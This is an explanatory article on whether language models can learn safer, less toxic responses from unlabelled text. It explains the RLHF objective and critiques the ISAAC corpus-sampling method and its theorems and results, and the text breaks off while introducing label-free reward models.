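# Can language models learn safer responses from raw text, without human preference labels?

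## What does it mean to say that raw text already contains alignment signals?

Developers usually make language models safer by having annotators compare many responses, then training the models further to favour the kind the annotators preferred. Learning safer responses from raw text is a proposed alternative that doesn't first require people to judge the models' answers. People also wrote the text on which these models train, and it contains their courtesy, caution and disapproval. A cheaper method may therefore be able to draw from the text much of what annotators are now paid to supply.

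Liang (2026) states the claim most boldly in *TEMP*, a post on his own website. He writes that "alignment signals already exist in the raw corpus" and that a good sampling strategy is enough to use them. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as people want. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined this as being helpful, honest and harmless. Most of the work on raw text concerns harmlessness, which means the model should not insult people, express bigotry or help with dangerous acts.

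Raw text contains alignment signals if something in it can be used to distinguish kind replies and careful advice from their opposites without human labels. Good examples alone are not enough, since any large corpus contains them along with plenty of bad ones. The standard method uses human preference labels to make this distinction, so a signal in raw text would have to replace those labels.

### Pretraining, preference labels and RLHF

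Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. Text comes cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. For a document $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to make

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible. The sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually followed. Repeating this over a very large body of text produces a base model: a model with wide knowledge of how text continues, which nobody has yet trained to follow instructions or to be safe. Nothing in the sum depends on whether a sentence is kind or true. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, draws the consequence: the objective rewards imitation of the internet as it is, including its insults, its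 falsehoods, its leaked personal details and its over-represented opinions.

Preference labels are the usual remedy. Suppose someone writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop. Response A suggests talking to the neighbour and, if that fails, complaining to the council. Response B suggests putting something in the dog's food. An annotator reads both and picks A, without having to give a reason. One preference label consists of the prompt, the two responses, and the annotator's choice.

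To turn many such choices into something usable in training, researchers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, annotators should pick each about half the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, they should pick A about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$ over the labelled pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

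Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both responses' scores leaves every prediction the same. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the data therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt, and a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning by itself. This makes it a little easier to get a reward from text, because the method only has to get the differences right among responses to the same prompt and doesn't have to measure how good each one is in absolute terms.

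In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label responses, a reward model learns from the labels, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that responses with high scores become more probable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the early applications to large language models, in which labellers chose the best of four responses at a time. About 5,000 choices were enough to make a model continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For summaries, the team collected 60,000. The labels were also noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summary tasks, where guessing would give 25%, and they agreed with their hired labellers less often than that. Expense and disagreement are much of the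 reason for seeking alternatives to human labels.

### The prior and the tilt

If reinforcement learning did nothing except raise the reward, the best possible model would be a useless one. It would put all its probability on whichever response scored highest and repeat it for ever. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probabilities of the starting model and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for those of the model in training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

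$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $p$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A line of algebra gives the best answer. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums combine into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}},$$

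and, apart from a constant, this is minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$. In short, it is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

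Korbak reads the formula as Bayesian inference. The starting model is a prior, the exponentiated reward plays the part of evidence about what people want, and $\pi^*$ is the prior after taking that evidence into account. The prior over text supplies the candidates and the reward tilts the balance among them. (The formula describes the target. Ziegler and colleagues computed it for an artificial reward and found their trained models well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.)

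In the barking dog example, suppose the only possible responses are A, the sensible reply, and B, the advice to use poison. Suppose also that the base model learned from an unpleasant forum and gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. The reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0. With $\beta = 1$, A gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$ and B a weight of $0.8 \times e^0 = 0.8$. Dividing by the total gives A a probability of 0.65, so the tilt has made A the more likely response. A weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, raises A to 0.93. A stronger one, $\beta = 4$, raises it only to 0.29, so the model still recommends poison most of the time.

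The prior matters just as much. If the base model had given A a probability of one in a thousand, the same reward with $\beta = 1$ would raise it to only about 0.7%, and if the probability had been zero, no finite reward could raise it. So even in RLHF, much of the model's behavior comes from raw text. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this openly. They asked people to judge only style, and left the penalty, which keeps the model close to the prior, to keep the stories coherent and on topic. Nobody disputes that text can supply $p$, but there is disagreement about whether text alone can also supply $r$ by showing which responses should become more likely.

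### Three claims that people run together

"The signal is in the data" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

1. Safe responses are the commoner ones. Among responses to similar contexts, they form larger groups than the unsafe ones do. This is the safety majority assumption.
2. The structure of unlabelled text, such as which passage follows which, is enough to train a reward model.
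3. A model trained on text already represents what people prefer, and a light intervention can make it act on what it represents.

If the safety majority assumption about $p$ holds, frequency can serve as the reward, so no separate one is needed. Setting $r = \log p$ in the formula makes the optimum proportional to $p^{\,1+1/\beta}$, a sharpened version of the prior in which likely responses become even more likely. With $\beta = 1$, a sensible reply with probability 0.8 rises to 0.94. On the unpleasant forum, where the same reply has probability 0.2, it falls to 0.06. Sharpening amplifies whatever the majority is, so it favors safer responses only if the assumption holds.

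*Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method called ISAAC on this idea. An earlier preprint, *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports the observation behind the method, that unsafe responses are few and lie in the tail of the distribution. The ISAAC paper is much more modest than Liang's later post, and presents the method as a coarse first step that complements human feedback.

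Counting replies in a real pretraining corpus would settle whether the most common reply to a given context is usually safe. Researchers would sample contexts, group the replies to each by meaning, ask people to label each group as safe or unsafe, and measure how often the largest group is safe. Counting all the safe replies together would not be enough, because they can be the majority even when the largest group is unsafe. Suppose a hostile message draws 100 replies, of which 60 are decent but split evenly among twelve meanings, while the other 40 are the same jeer. The jeer is then the largest group, since each decent group has only five replies. An average over all contexts would also mislead, because most conversation is harmless and would outweigh the cases that matter. For practical purposes, the assumption fails if the unsafe group tends to be largest when someone is asking for something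 dangerous or trying to start a fight.

The claim that unlabelled text can train a reward model is about $r$, and it could be true even on the unpleasant forum. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) try this by splitting web documents into a beginning and an ending. They treat the true ending as the preferred response and an ending from elsewhere as the rejected one, which gives Bradley–Terry pairs without human annotation. They report steady gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical web text.

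To test for safety, though, we need to compare two fluent, relevant responses that differ only in whether they do harm. If a text-trained reward model picks the harmless one, and makes a language model's answers safer when it replaces the human-trained reward in RLHF, that would support the claim. If its advantage disappears once both responses are on topic, it has learned relevance, which is useful but different from safety. A good benchmark score alone cannot distinguish these cases. For example, Li and colleagues trained two reward models for images and text on different halves of the same data. The models tied on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 percentage points at spotting invented details.

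A base model may assign insults a high probability in some setting and still carry, in its internal activations, the information that people resent them, because the same corpus is full of people saying so. Researchers use the term elicitation for bringing out such knowledge. The best-known early evidence comes from Askell and colleagues, who placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the input to language models and found that the models then behaved much like polite assistants. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

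We should look for that gap between what the examples contained and what the model did. If a few examples without any safety content reliably make a model behave safely, its knowledge of safe conduct must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining. If the model behaves safely only in situations that the examples cover, then the examples taught it to. The claim would also fail in its second half if a model could tell good responses from bad when asked but still produced the bad ones. Askell and colleagues had a related worry that a prompted model may only be imitating some blend of its training text, and so may seem honest without being so, for instance by implying that it can book a flight.

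RLHF lends this last claim some indirect support. Ziegler's reward model started as the pretrained language model with one new layer on top, and for the two style tasks 20,000 labels worked no better than 5,000. That seems too few to teach a model what cheerfulness is. More plausibly, the model already had the concept and the labels identified it as the one to reward. However, cheerfulness is an easy case, and the method still used a few thousand human labels.

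One of the three claims can be false while another is true. If most replies to a taunt on a forum are insults, but other readers regularly object, the safety majority assumption is false there, though the claim about representation may well be true. Most replies in a corpus could also be decent while a reward model learns nothing about decency from how beginnings are paired with endings. Showing that a prompt can steer a base model is therefore no evidence that the most common reply is the safe one.

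### Human input that "label-free" can hide

A method is label-free if its training uses no human preference or safety labels. It can still use a good deal of other guidance, so the term means little unless we specify that guidance.

Written principles are the clearest example of human guidance without preference labels. In constitutional training, a model judges or rewrites responses according to written rules. Li and colleagues count such pipelines among the label-free alternatives, but people still decide what the rules should be. Example answers also carry human guidance. Two members of Askell's team wrote the 14 conversations by hand, and although they did it quickly and without tuning, they were showing the model what a good assistant sounds like.

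Choosing mathematical web pages over forum quarrels is an easily overlooked judgement about quality, made once for millions of tokens. Some corpora also contain judgements of their own. Askell and colleagues gave their reward models an extra round of pretraining on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's reverted vandalism because such data encode what people prefer. Nobody commissioned those votes and reversals, but an upvote still records a judgement that one answer is better than another, so it is effectively a preference label. The ISAAC experiments depend on labels in a different way. They use DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,000 Reddit exchanges that researchers assembled and labelled for safety work, and Liang and colleagues set the unsafe share of the training data at 4%, 10% or 30%. The sampling method doesn't use the labels, but the researchers needed them to set those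 shares, which determine whether the safety majority assumption holds.

A classifier trained on labels can indirectly supply an annotator's judgments. Liang and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes a label-free version of their method and a variant that discards whatever a safety classifier flags before sampling begins. Researchers also use classifiers to evaluate results. The ISAAC team trained one on DiaSafety's labels, reached an accuracy of about 81%, and had five people check the responses it flagged. Using labels for evaluation is legitimate, and some form of it is unavoidable, because no one can show that a response is safe without asking at some point what people consider safe. The labels become a hidden input only when the evaluation scores are used to change the method's design.

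Li's vision-language reward model shows how human labels can have a small influence on a method that trains without them. Its training pairs need no annotator because each ranks a caption above an altered copy, such as one in which a red fence becomes blue. But the researchers used a benchmark of human-labelled pairs to choose which of the network's 36 layers to read from. That choice conveys at most about five bits of information, whereas Ziegler's 5,000 four-way choices could convey up to 10,000. In the model where Li and colleagues measured the effect in a full run, the chosen layer was 5.8 points more accurate than the last layer. They therefore treat that benchmark as development data and base their claims on two others.

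The same study starts from an "Instruct" model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. This earlier training is perhaps the most common hidden input and the most damaging to the hypothesis. When a method gets good behaviour from such a model, or improves the answers of a commercial chat model, as Liang and colleagues do with GPT-4 and Claude, the behaviour may come from pretraining text or from earlier human feedback, and the experiment cannot show which. Separating the two requires a base model whose pretraining corpus contains no transcripts from models that people had already made safe.

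## How can safer responses be sampled from a corpus without labels?

Liang and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to apply the safety majority assumption. Their method looks up how people replied in similar conversations, finds the most common kinds of reply, and trains a model on those. They first published it in 2023 as TEMP. The 2025 version is called ISAAC, short for "Intrinsically Supervised Alignments by Assessing Corpus". ISAAC adds tests on newer chat models, but most of its other results are identical to those in the 2023 preprint, so the two papers amount to one set of experiments.

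### From raw pairs to replacement replies

ISAAC starts from a list of pairs, each consisting of a context (what a user wrote) and the response somebody gave. The responses are not marked as safe or unsafe. Suppose one context is a post by someone who has just failed a driving test for the third time, and the response is a jeer. ISAAC searches for a better response for the model to learn instead.

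The algorithm first collects the pairs with the most similar contexts. An encoder such as RoBERTa, itself pretrained on raw text, turns every context into a vector, and contexts with nearby vectors count as similar. This might produce a hundred posts about failed tests, each paired with a response. The algorithm then encodes the responses and groups them by meaning with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points within a chosen distance of one another. In this example, 40 responses might offer encouragement, 25 ask what went wrong, 20 recommend another instructor, and 15 jeer.

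Dividing by the total gives the clusters shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Drawing replies at those rates would only reproduce the corpus, jeers included, so ISAAC shifts the rates towards the large clusters. It can drop the smallest ones altogether, using two cut-offs whose values neither paper reports. Then it applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{\max(N_1 - N_{\text{last}},\ 0.001)}, \qquad \hat d_i = \frac{\exp\big(N_i/(\mathrm{SI}\cdot\tau)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(N_j/(\mathrm{SI}\cdot\tau)\big)}.$$

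$N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_{\text{last}}$ are the sizes of the largest, second-largest and smallest clusters, and $\tau$ is a temperature that the researchers set. The lower the product $\mathrm{SI}\cdot\tau$, the more probability the large clusters gain. SI, the "sensitive indicator", is close to 1 when the largest cluster is much larger than the others and close to 0 when the top two are nearly tied, so this effect is strongest in near-ties. The 2023 preprint prints $N_2$ in the denominator too, presumably a misprint, since that would fix SI at 1 in almost every case. A simpler alternative is winner-take-all, which always draws from the largest cluster.

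Finally, ISAAC draws $M$ replacement responses $\tilde r_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde r_{i,M}$ for each original pair $(u_i, r_i)$ and trains a model to make all of them likely, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sum_{l=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(\tilde r_{i,l} \mid u_i, r_i).$$

Training runs in stages, and each stage draws new replacements so that the model can't simply memorise one set. Using several targets at once pushes the model towards a general reply somewhere between them. The trained model can be the chatbot itself or a separate rewriter that replaces a chatbot's response with a safer one. The team used T5, a small text-to-text model, as the rewriter.

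### How much depends on the temperature

Neither paper gives a numerical example, but the driving-test shares can illustrate the formula. SI is $(0.40-0.25)/(0.40-0.15) = 0.6$. With $\tau = 0.2$, the encouraging cluster rises from 40% to 62.5% and the jeers fall from 15% to about 7.8%, as intended. With $\tau = 1$, the four probabilities become 32%, 25%, 23% and 21%. The jeers are then more likely than in the raw corpus, because the softmax flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. Neither paper reports the temperature used in the experiments.

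Like any sharpening, this amplifies unsafe replies just as much when they are the most common. If the 40 most common replies had been the jeers, $\tau = 0.2$ would have raised their share from 40% to 62.5%.

SI also cancels the gap between the top two clusters out of the ratio of their softmax probabilities, which becomes $\exp\big((N_1 - N_{\text{last}})/\tau\big)$. If the top clusters hold 36% and 35% of the replies and the smallest holds 1%, then at $\tau = 0.2$ the largest cluster is nearly six times as likely to be sampled as the second, despite leading by only one percentage point. When one of the two is safe and the other isn't, a small chance difference in sampling decides which one the model mostly learns. If the two tie exactly, SI is zero and the formula divides by zero.

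It also matters whether $N$ is a share or a raw count. Liang and colleagues define the distribution in shares but describe $N$ as a size. With counts of 40, 25, 20 and 15, the largest cluster at $\tau = 1$ would be about 3.3 million times as likely as the next, so softmax would be winner-take-all in practice. They found large differences between softmax and winner-take-all in their experiments, so they probably used shares.

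### The two theorems

ISAAC has two theorems, which are proved in an appendix to the TEMP preprint. Theorem 1 states that random sampling leaves the proportion of unsafe responses unchanged. Let $P$ be that proportion and $q$ the chance that a draw replaces a given response. Replacement turns a fraction $P \cdot q(1-P)$ of responses from unsafe to safe, and a fraction $(1-P)\cdot qP$ from safe to unsafe. These fractions are equal, so $P$ does not change. The theorem is correct, and it makes random replacement the right baseline for other sampling methods.

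Theorem 2, "Convex Sampling", is meant to justify the method. It has two conditions. The first is a strict form of the safety majority assumption: there are at least as many safe clusters as unsafe ones, and when each group is sorted by size, each unsafe cluster is smaller than the safe cluster of the same rank. The second is that the sampling function is convex, meaning it curves upwards, as squares and exponentials do. According to the theorem, the unsafe proportion falls if both conditions hold.

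The proof starts correctly from the fact that a convex function's slope rises with cluster size. Liang and colleagues then argue that, because the shares add up to one, the slope must be positive for larger clusters and negative for smaller ones, so larger clusters gain probability and smaller ones lose it. Neither step follows. The slope describes how the output changes with the input, but it doesn't determine whether the output is larger than the input. An unsafe cluster can also be smaller than the safe cluster of the same rank without being one of the small clusters overall.

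The conclusion is false as stated, as a counterexample that appears in neither paper shows. Suppose there is one safe cluster with a share of 0.40, thirty safe clusters of 0.01 each, and one unsafe cluster of 0.30. Both conditions hold if the clusters are sorted from largest to smallest. When the reward is $\log p$ and $\beta = 1$, combining the prior and the tilt squares the shares. The large safe cluster then has a weight of 0.16, the thirty small ones have 0.003 in total, and the unsafe one has 0.09. The unsafe proportion rises from 30% to about 36%, even though most replies were safe, because sharpening reduces the small safe clusters' combined proportion from 30% to about 1%.

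The definition doesn't give a sort order. Sorting from smallest to largest excludes this case, since the smallest safe cluster is smaller than the unsafe one. But the theorem still fails for safe clusters of 0.39 and 0.22 and unsafe clusters of 0.38 and 0.01. These meet the condition in both orders, yet squaring raises the unsafe proportion from 39% to about 42%.

To find a condition that works, suppose the method replaces each share $x$ with $g(x)$ and then rescales so that everything adds up to one. The unsafe proportion falls exactly when

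$$\frac{\sum_{\text{unsafe}} g(x)}{\sum_{\text{unsafe}} x} \;<\; \frac{\sum_{\text{safe}} g(x)}{\sum_{\text{safe}} x},$$

that is, when the unsafe clusters taken together grow by a smaller factor than the safe ones. Two things are enough to guarantee this. Every unsafe cluster must be smaller than every safe cluster, and $g(x)/x$ must rise with $x$, so that larger clusters grow by larger factors. Squaring meets the requirement on $g$. The exponential $\exp(x/T)$ meets it only for shares above $T$, which in ISAAC is $\mathrm{SI}\cdot\tau$. In the driving-test example, $T$ is 0.12 at the lower temperature, below all four shares, and 0.6 at the higher one, above all of them. The same convex function therefore helps in one case and does harm in the other.

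The problem gets worse if the theorem is read as being about the softmax after rescaling instead of the bare exponential. With SI held fixed, a softmax probability is convex in its own cluster's share only while that probability is below one half. At $\tau = 1$, all four probabilities are below one half, so the theorem's condition holds, but the jeers become more common. At $\tau = 0.2$, the top probability is 62.5%, so the condition fails, but the jeers become rarer.

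Winner-take-all samples a reply from the largest cluster of replies to a context. If each cluster is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the method produces a safe reply as often as the largest cluster is safe.

### Are unsafe replies in the minority?

The ISAAC paper supports the assumption partly by citing research on Reddit. For *The Constant in HATE*, Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024) collected 1.5 million comments in six languages and had native speakers label a random sample for toxicity, which included hate speech, abuse and cyberbullying. Across five of the languages, 190 of 1,505 comments (about 13%) were toxic, with 5% for German and 23% for Spanish. The researchers left Turkish out of this total, and 120 of its 300 comments were toxic.

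In all six languages, most comments are not toxic. But this result pools comments from every kind of conversation, while ISAAC depends on unsafe replies being a minority among replies to similar contexts. Tufa and colleagues found that toxicity varies strongly by topic, with politics, world news and activism among the most toxic. This comparison is rough because it uses a list of offensive words, and only 17% of the comments the list flagged in the labelled sample were toxic. The study also didn't measure whether toxic comments differ in meaning from the rest, which is ISAAC's other assumption.

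ISAAC's main dataset, DiaSafety, can't be used to estimate how often people on Reddit reply unsafely, because it was built to study unsafe replies. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, chose subreddits where such replies are easy to find, added some chatbot responses, and used a classifier to pick out likely unsafe cases for annotators to judge. The resulting dataset has 6,311 safe pairs and 5,181 unsafe ones, so the 45% unsafe share reflects how the replies were selected.

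Replies in DiaSafety are also hard to sort by meaning, because Sun and colleagues removed every response that is offensive by itself and kept those that are unsafe only because of what came before. For example, "I think so" is harmless after a remark about the weather but unsafe after a racist generalisation. A classifier they trained on the data reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 84.0 when given the context and 70.6 when given only the response. ISAAC's second clustering step uses only the response, so it relies on the first step to separate contexts in which agreement is fine from those in which it is not, but two posts on one topic can take opposite sides while using nearly the same words.

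Liang and colleagues' most direct evidence is a set of plots showing the reply clusters for eight groups of similar contexts. In four groups, most replies are safe. In the other four, unsafe replies dominate, but the largest cluster is generally safer than the rest. If that pattern were typical, it would support winner-take-all, because scattered unsafe replies can outnumber the safe ones without forming the largest cluster. But eight examples are too few to estimate how often the pattern holds, and the TEMP preprint acknowledges that the method works poorly where unsafe samples dominate.

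### The results on DiaSafety

Liang and colleagues' main test used the 501 items in the DiaSafety test set whose original response is unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of these items that had a safe response after treatment, so the untreated responses score zero. ISAAC scored 78.2% when 4% of the training responses were unsafe, 61.9% when 10% were, and 43.7% when 30% were. Random replacement scored 52.3%.

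When 4% of the training responses were unsafe, the method produced 392 safe responses and random replacement produced 262, a difference far too large to be luck. When 30% were unsafe, it did worse than random replacement, so a safe majority in the corpus as a whole is evidently not enough for the method to beat random replacement.

Neither paper states which version of the training data the random replacement baseline used. If it had used the version with 4% unsafe responses, we would expect a much higher score than 52.3%, unless the unsafe responses were heavily concentrated around the test contexts. The score is close to 54%, the proportion of safe responses in the full test set, which suggests that the replacements came from DiaSafety's ordinary mixture. If so, some of ISAAC's advantage at 4% comes from cleaner training data rather than from its sampling. Running the random baseline at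 each of the three levels would test this.

The score depended heavily on two settings. Without SI, the score at 4% dropped from 78.2% to 50.3%, slightly below random replacement. SI is never greater than 1, so it can only lower the temperature, and a lower fixed temperature might have worked equally well. The papers don't report that comparison. The clustering threshold had an even larger effect: raising the distance at which DBSCAN joins replies from 0.22 to 0.42 cut the score to 29.7%. A looser threshold merges clusters, so safe and unsafe replies can end up in the same one, but that alone should lower the score only to that of a random draw from similar conversations. Liang and colleagues treat the threshold as a way to trade safety against variety and don't explain how they chose 0.22. If they used safety scores to choose it, labels influenced the method even though it doesn't train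 on them.

The gain in safety comes with a large loss of variety. Entropy, used here to measure how varied the responses are, was 8.65 for the original responses, 8.10 at the looser threshold and 4.58 at the stricter one. In the TEMP preprint's sample outputs, a user who calls himself a pathetic loser gets the reply "I'm not sure, but I do know that you are a good person." A crude sexual remark about a woman gets the same sentence with "she is" in place of "you are". Two different hostile messages both get the answer that it is "a good idea to get it done".

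Replies like these avoid giving offence, but DiaSafety also covers cases where someone mentions suicide or asks for medical advice. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), a paper on harmful escalation in chatbot conversations, uses DiaSafety because neutral engagement can itself count as a safety failure in this dataset. A method that favours the most common and blandest reply is weakest in these cases, and neither paper on ISAAC reports scores by type of risk.

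Liang and colleagues also compare ISAAC with four existing safety detectors, which flag unsafe responses so that a stock phrase can replace them. The detectors scored between 45.7% and 55.5% on the same 501 items, all worse than ISAAC's 4%. However, Sun and colleagues had already shown that these detectors do badly on DiaSafety because they mostly detect language that is offensive in itself. The classifier that Sun's team trained on DiaSafety separated safe from unsafe responses with an F1 score of 85.7, compared with 66.5 for the best of the four. Liang and colleagues did not include this classifier, which would have been a much stronger baseline.

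### How the scores were made

The researchers also rely on labels to measure safety. The annotators checked only the responses that the DiaSafety-trained classifier had flagged as unsafe, which corrects false alarms but not misses. If the classifier misses a fifth of the unsafe responses, these count as safe, and every reported score is somewhat too high. The labels also have weaknesses, since the annotators who built DiaSafety agreed little about replies to people at risk, with a kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

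Liang and colleagues estimate the classifier's error at 1.7 percentage points, assuming that it catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. The error is this small only because about 46% of the test set is unsafe, so misses and false alarms nearly cancel. For a chatbot that gives unsafe responses 10% of the time, the same classifier would flag 26% of responses as unsafe. The human check is therefore essential for the safer models, but it requires the same kind of human labelling that the method avoids in training.

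The variant that filters out flagged responses before sampling also uses labels in training. On the full DiaSafety test set, it scored between 73.7% and 77.2%, while detectors that substitute stock phrases scored between 75.2% and 79.6%, but its responses were more varied. ISAAC's introduction reports diversity gains of "0.03 in DIST-2 and 0.62 in Entropy" (DIST-2 is the proportion of distinct word pairs), but DIST-2 appears only in the table for this label-assisted version. In the table for the label-free version, that version's safest setting had the lowest entropy of any method.

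### Rewriting the answers of chat models

The 2025 paper claims that ISAAC improves even models that developers had already aligned. To test this, the team applied the rewriter to the responses of five chat models and again measured safety on the unsafe DiaSafety items.

| Model | Safety, alone | Safety, rewritten | Entropy, alone | Entropy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.6% | 84.8% | 9.75 | 9.20 |
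| Claude | 74.3% | 75.6% | 10.61 | 9.18 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 48.5% | 58.1% | 8.34 | 7.64 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 78.6% | 88.6% | 9.98 | 9.06 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 93.6% | 93.6% | 8.56 | 8.41 |

The gains were substantial for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2, but Claude's gain was seven responses out of 501, and Phi-3 had none. In every case the rewritten responses were less varied. They were also less closely tied to what the user had written, judging by how well a second model could reconstruct the context from the response.

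That loss makes the gains harder to interpret. Under a rule from 2021, DiaSafety counts medical suggestions from a general-purpose chatbot as unsafe, so a rewriter that turns a careful answer about someone's symptoms into a vague one would raise the safety score while making the answer worse. Without scores for each category, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from such rewrites. The experiment usefully shows that a small rewriter can raise the safety score of another system's output, but it didn't change the models themselves to make them respond more safely.

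### Planted insults in a booking corpus

To test whether safer replies lose information, Liang and colleagues used MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of conversations in which users book hotels, trains and restaurants. They inserted insults and swearing into a set fraction of the system's replies, trained booking models on the result, and then gave these models ordinary polite requests. They counted a dialogue as unsafe if the model produced any of the inserted language. Here, the algorithm puts only identical replies in the same cluster, and it groups contexts by the dataset's human labels, which describe what each turn is about, such as asking for a price, not whether it is safe.

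The table gives the fraction of unsafe dialogues when 10% of the training replies were poisoned.

| Booking model | Untreated | Softmax | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOIST | 0.135 | 0.268 | 0.025 |
| AuGPT | 0.162 | 0.292 | 0.044 |
| SimpleTOD | 0.173 | 0.085 | 0.030 |

Winner-take-all worked well for all three models, and SOLOIST's task completion rate fell only from 69.4% to 69.2%. Softmax nearly doubled the unsafe rate for two of the models. AuGPT's rate rose 80%, from 0.162 to 0.292, though ISAAC's table lists the change as an 80% fall. Random sampling left SOLOIST's unsafe rate almost unchanged at 0.138, as Theorem 1 predicts.

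Winner-take-all's low unsafe rate implies that the largest cluster was nearly always polite. If that cluster had often been unsafe, winner-take-all would have chosen it every time and done worse than softmax. Liang and colleagues explain the softmax result differently. They say that heavy poisoning breaks the strict safety majority assumption and that taking the maximum is then safer, but this can't be right as a general explanation.

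A more likely cause is the number of clusters. Polite booking replies repeat word for word, while an insult dropped into a sentence tends to make a new string, which forms its own cluster. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 60 have the same polite wording, 30 are split equally among three other polite wordings, and the last 10 are rude in ten different ways. SI is then about 0.85. At $\tau = 0.2$, each rude cluster gets only a small probability, but the total for all ten rises from 10% to 21%. Winner-take-all brings it to zero. The paper's explanation is correct in the narrow sense that the strict assumption fails here, with ten unsafe clusters and only four safe ones. But there are plenty of polite replies, and the unsafe total rises because the temperature is too high for clusters this small. This account doesn't explain SimpleTOD, whose unsafe rate halved under softmax.

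With 4% of replies poisoned, SOLOIST's unsafe rate fell from 0.0090 to 0.0020 with softmax, 0.0028 with winner-take-all, and 0.0038 with random sampling. Since random sampling also lowered the rate, more than half of the improvement did not come from sharpening. Other tests in the TEMP preprint suggest that training on several targets, in several stages, mostly helps the models keep their information. For winner-take-all, these two refinements raised task success from 59.0% to 68.4% but did not make the model safer.

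Planted insults are close to an ideal case for the method because the researchers scattered them through the corpus regardless of what the user had said, and for nearly every rude reply the corpus has many polite ones that serve the same purpose. On a real forum, by contrast, hostile replies are concentrated under the posts that provoke them.

### From dialogue corpora to pretraining text

None of these experiments uses pretraining text. DiaSafety and MultiWOZ are already divided into contexts and responses, but most web pages aren't. To apply the method to a pretraining corpus, someone would have to decide what counts as a response in an encyclopedia article or a product manual, and then find enough similar contexts for each one. Liang and colleagues state that their unsafe fractions of 4% to 30% are higher than those in common pretraining corpora, but they give no measurement.

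The 2025 paper presents ISAAC only as a complement to human feedback, but Liang writes in the 2026 blog post that "you do not need reinforcement learning to achieve alignment". No experiment in either paper tests that claim. Testing it would require training one copy of a base model with ISAAC and another with RLHF, then comparing the two for safety and usefulness.

The post also mentions follow-up work with the same idea, including reports from major industry labs, but doesn't name any. The code is public, but no other group seems to have published a replication.

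Meade, Gella and colleagues, in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, also begin by finding similar contexts. But they retrieve responses already known to be safe and show these to the chatbot as examples, so somebody or something must have judged the responses beforehand. ISAAC replaces that judgement with a majority vote. A useful comparison would run both methods on the same contexts, with the same chatbot, to show how often the vote picks the kind of response a person would have chosen.

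## Can unlabelled web text train a reward model?

ISAAC can only choose among replies that people have written to similar posts. A reward model trained without labels would be more useful because it could score any response to any prompt, including the new responses a language model produces during training. Fan and colleagues try to build one by training on comparisons extracted from ordinary web pages, a method they call reward-based scaling.

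### Cutting comparisons out of web pages

The method joins documents into one stream of tokens and splits it into segments of 1,536. The first 512 tokens of each segment are the prefix, which serves as a prompt, and the other 1,024 are the continuation, which serves as a response. For each prefix, the method treats the true continuation as chosen and the continuations of the other segments in the same training batch as rejected.

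Suppose a batch has three stretches: a worked problem about the height of a room, a lesson on compound interest, and a forum question about light rays. The reward model scores every prefix with every continuation. With invented scores, the result might be:

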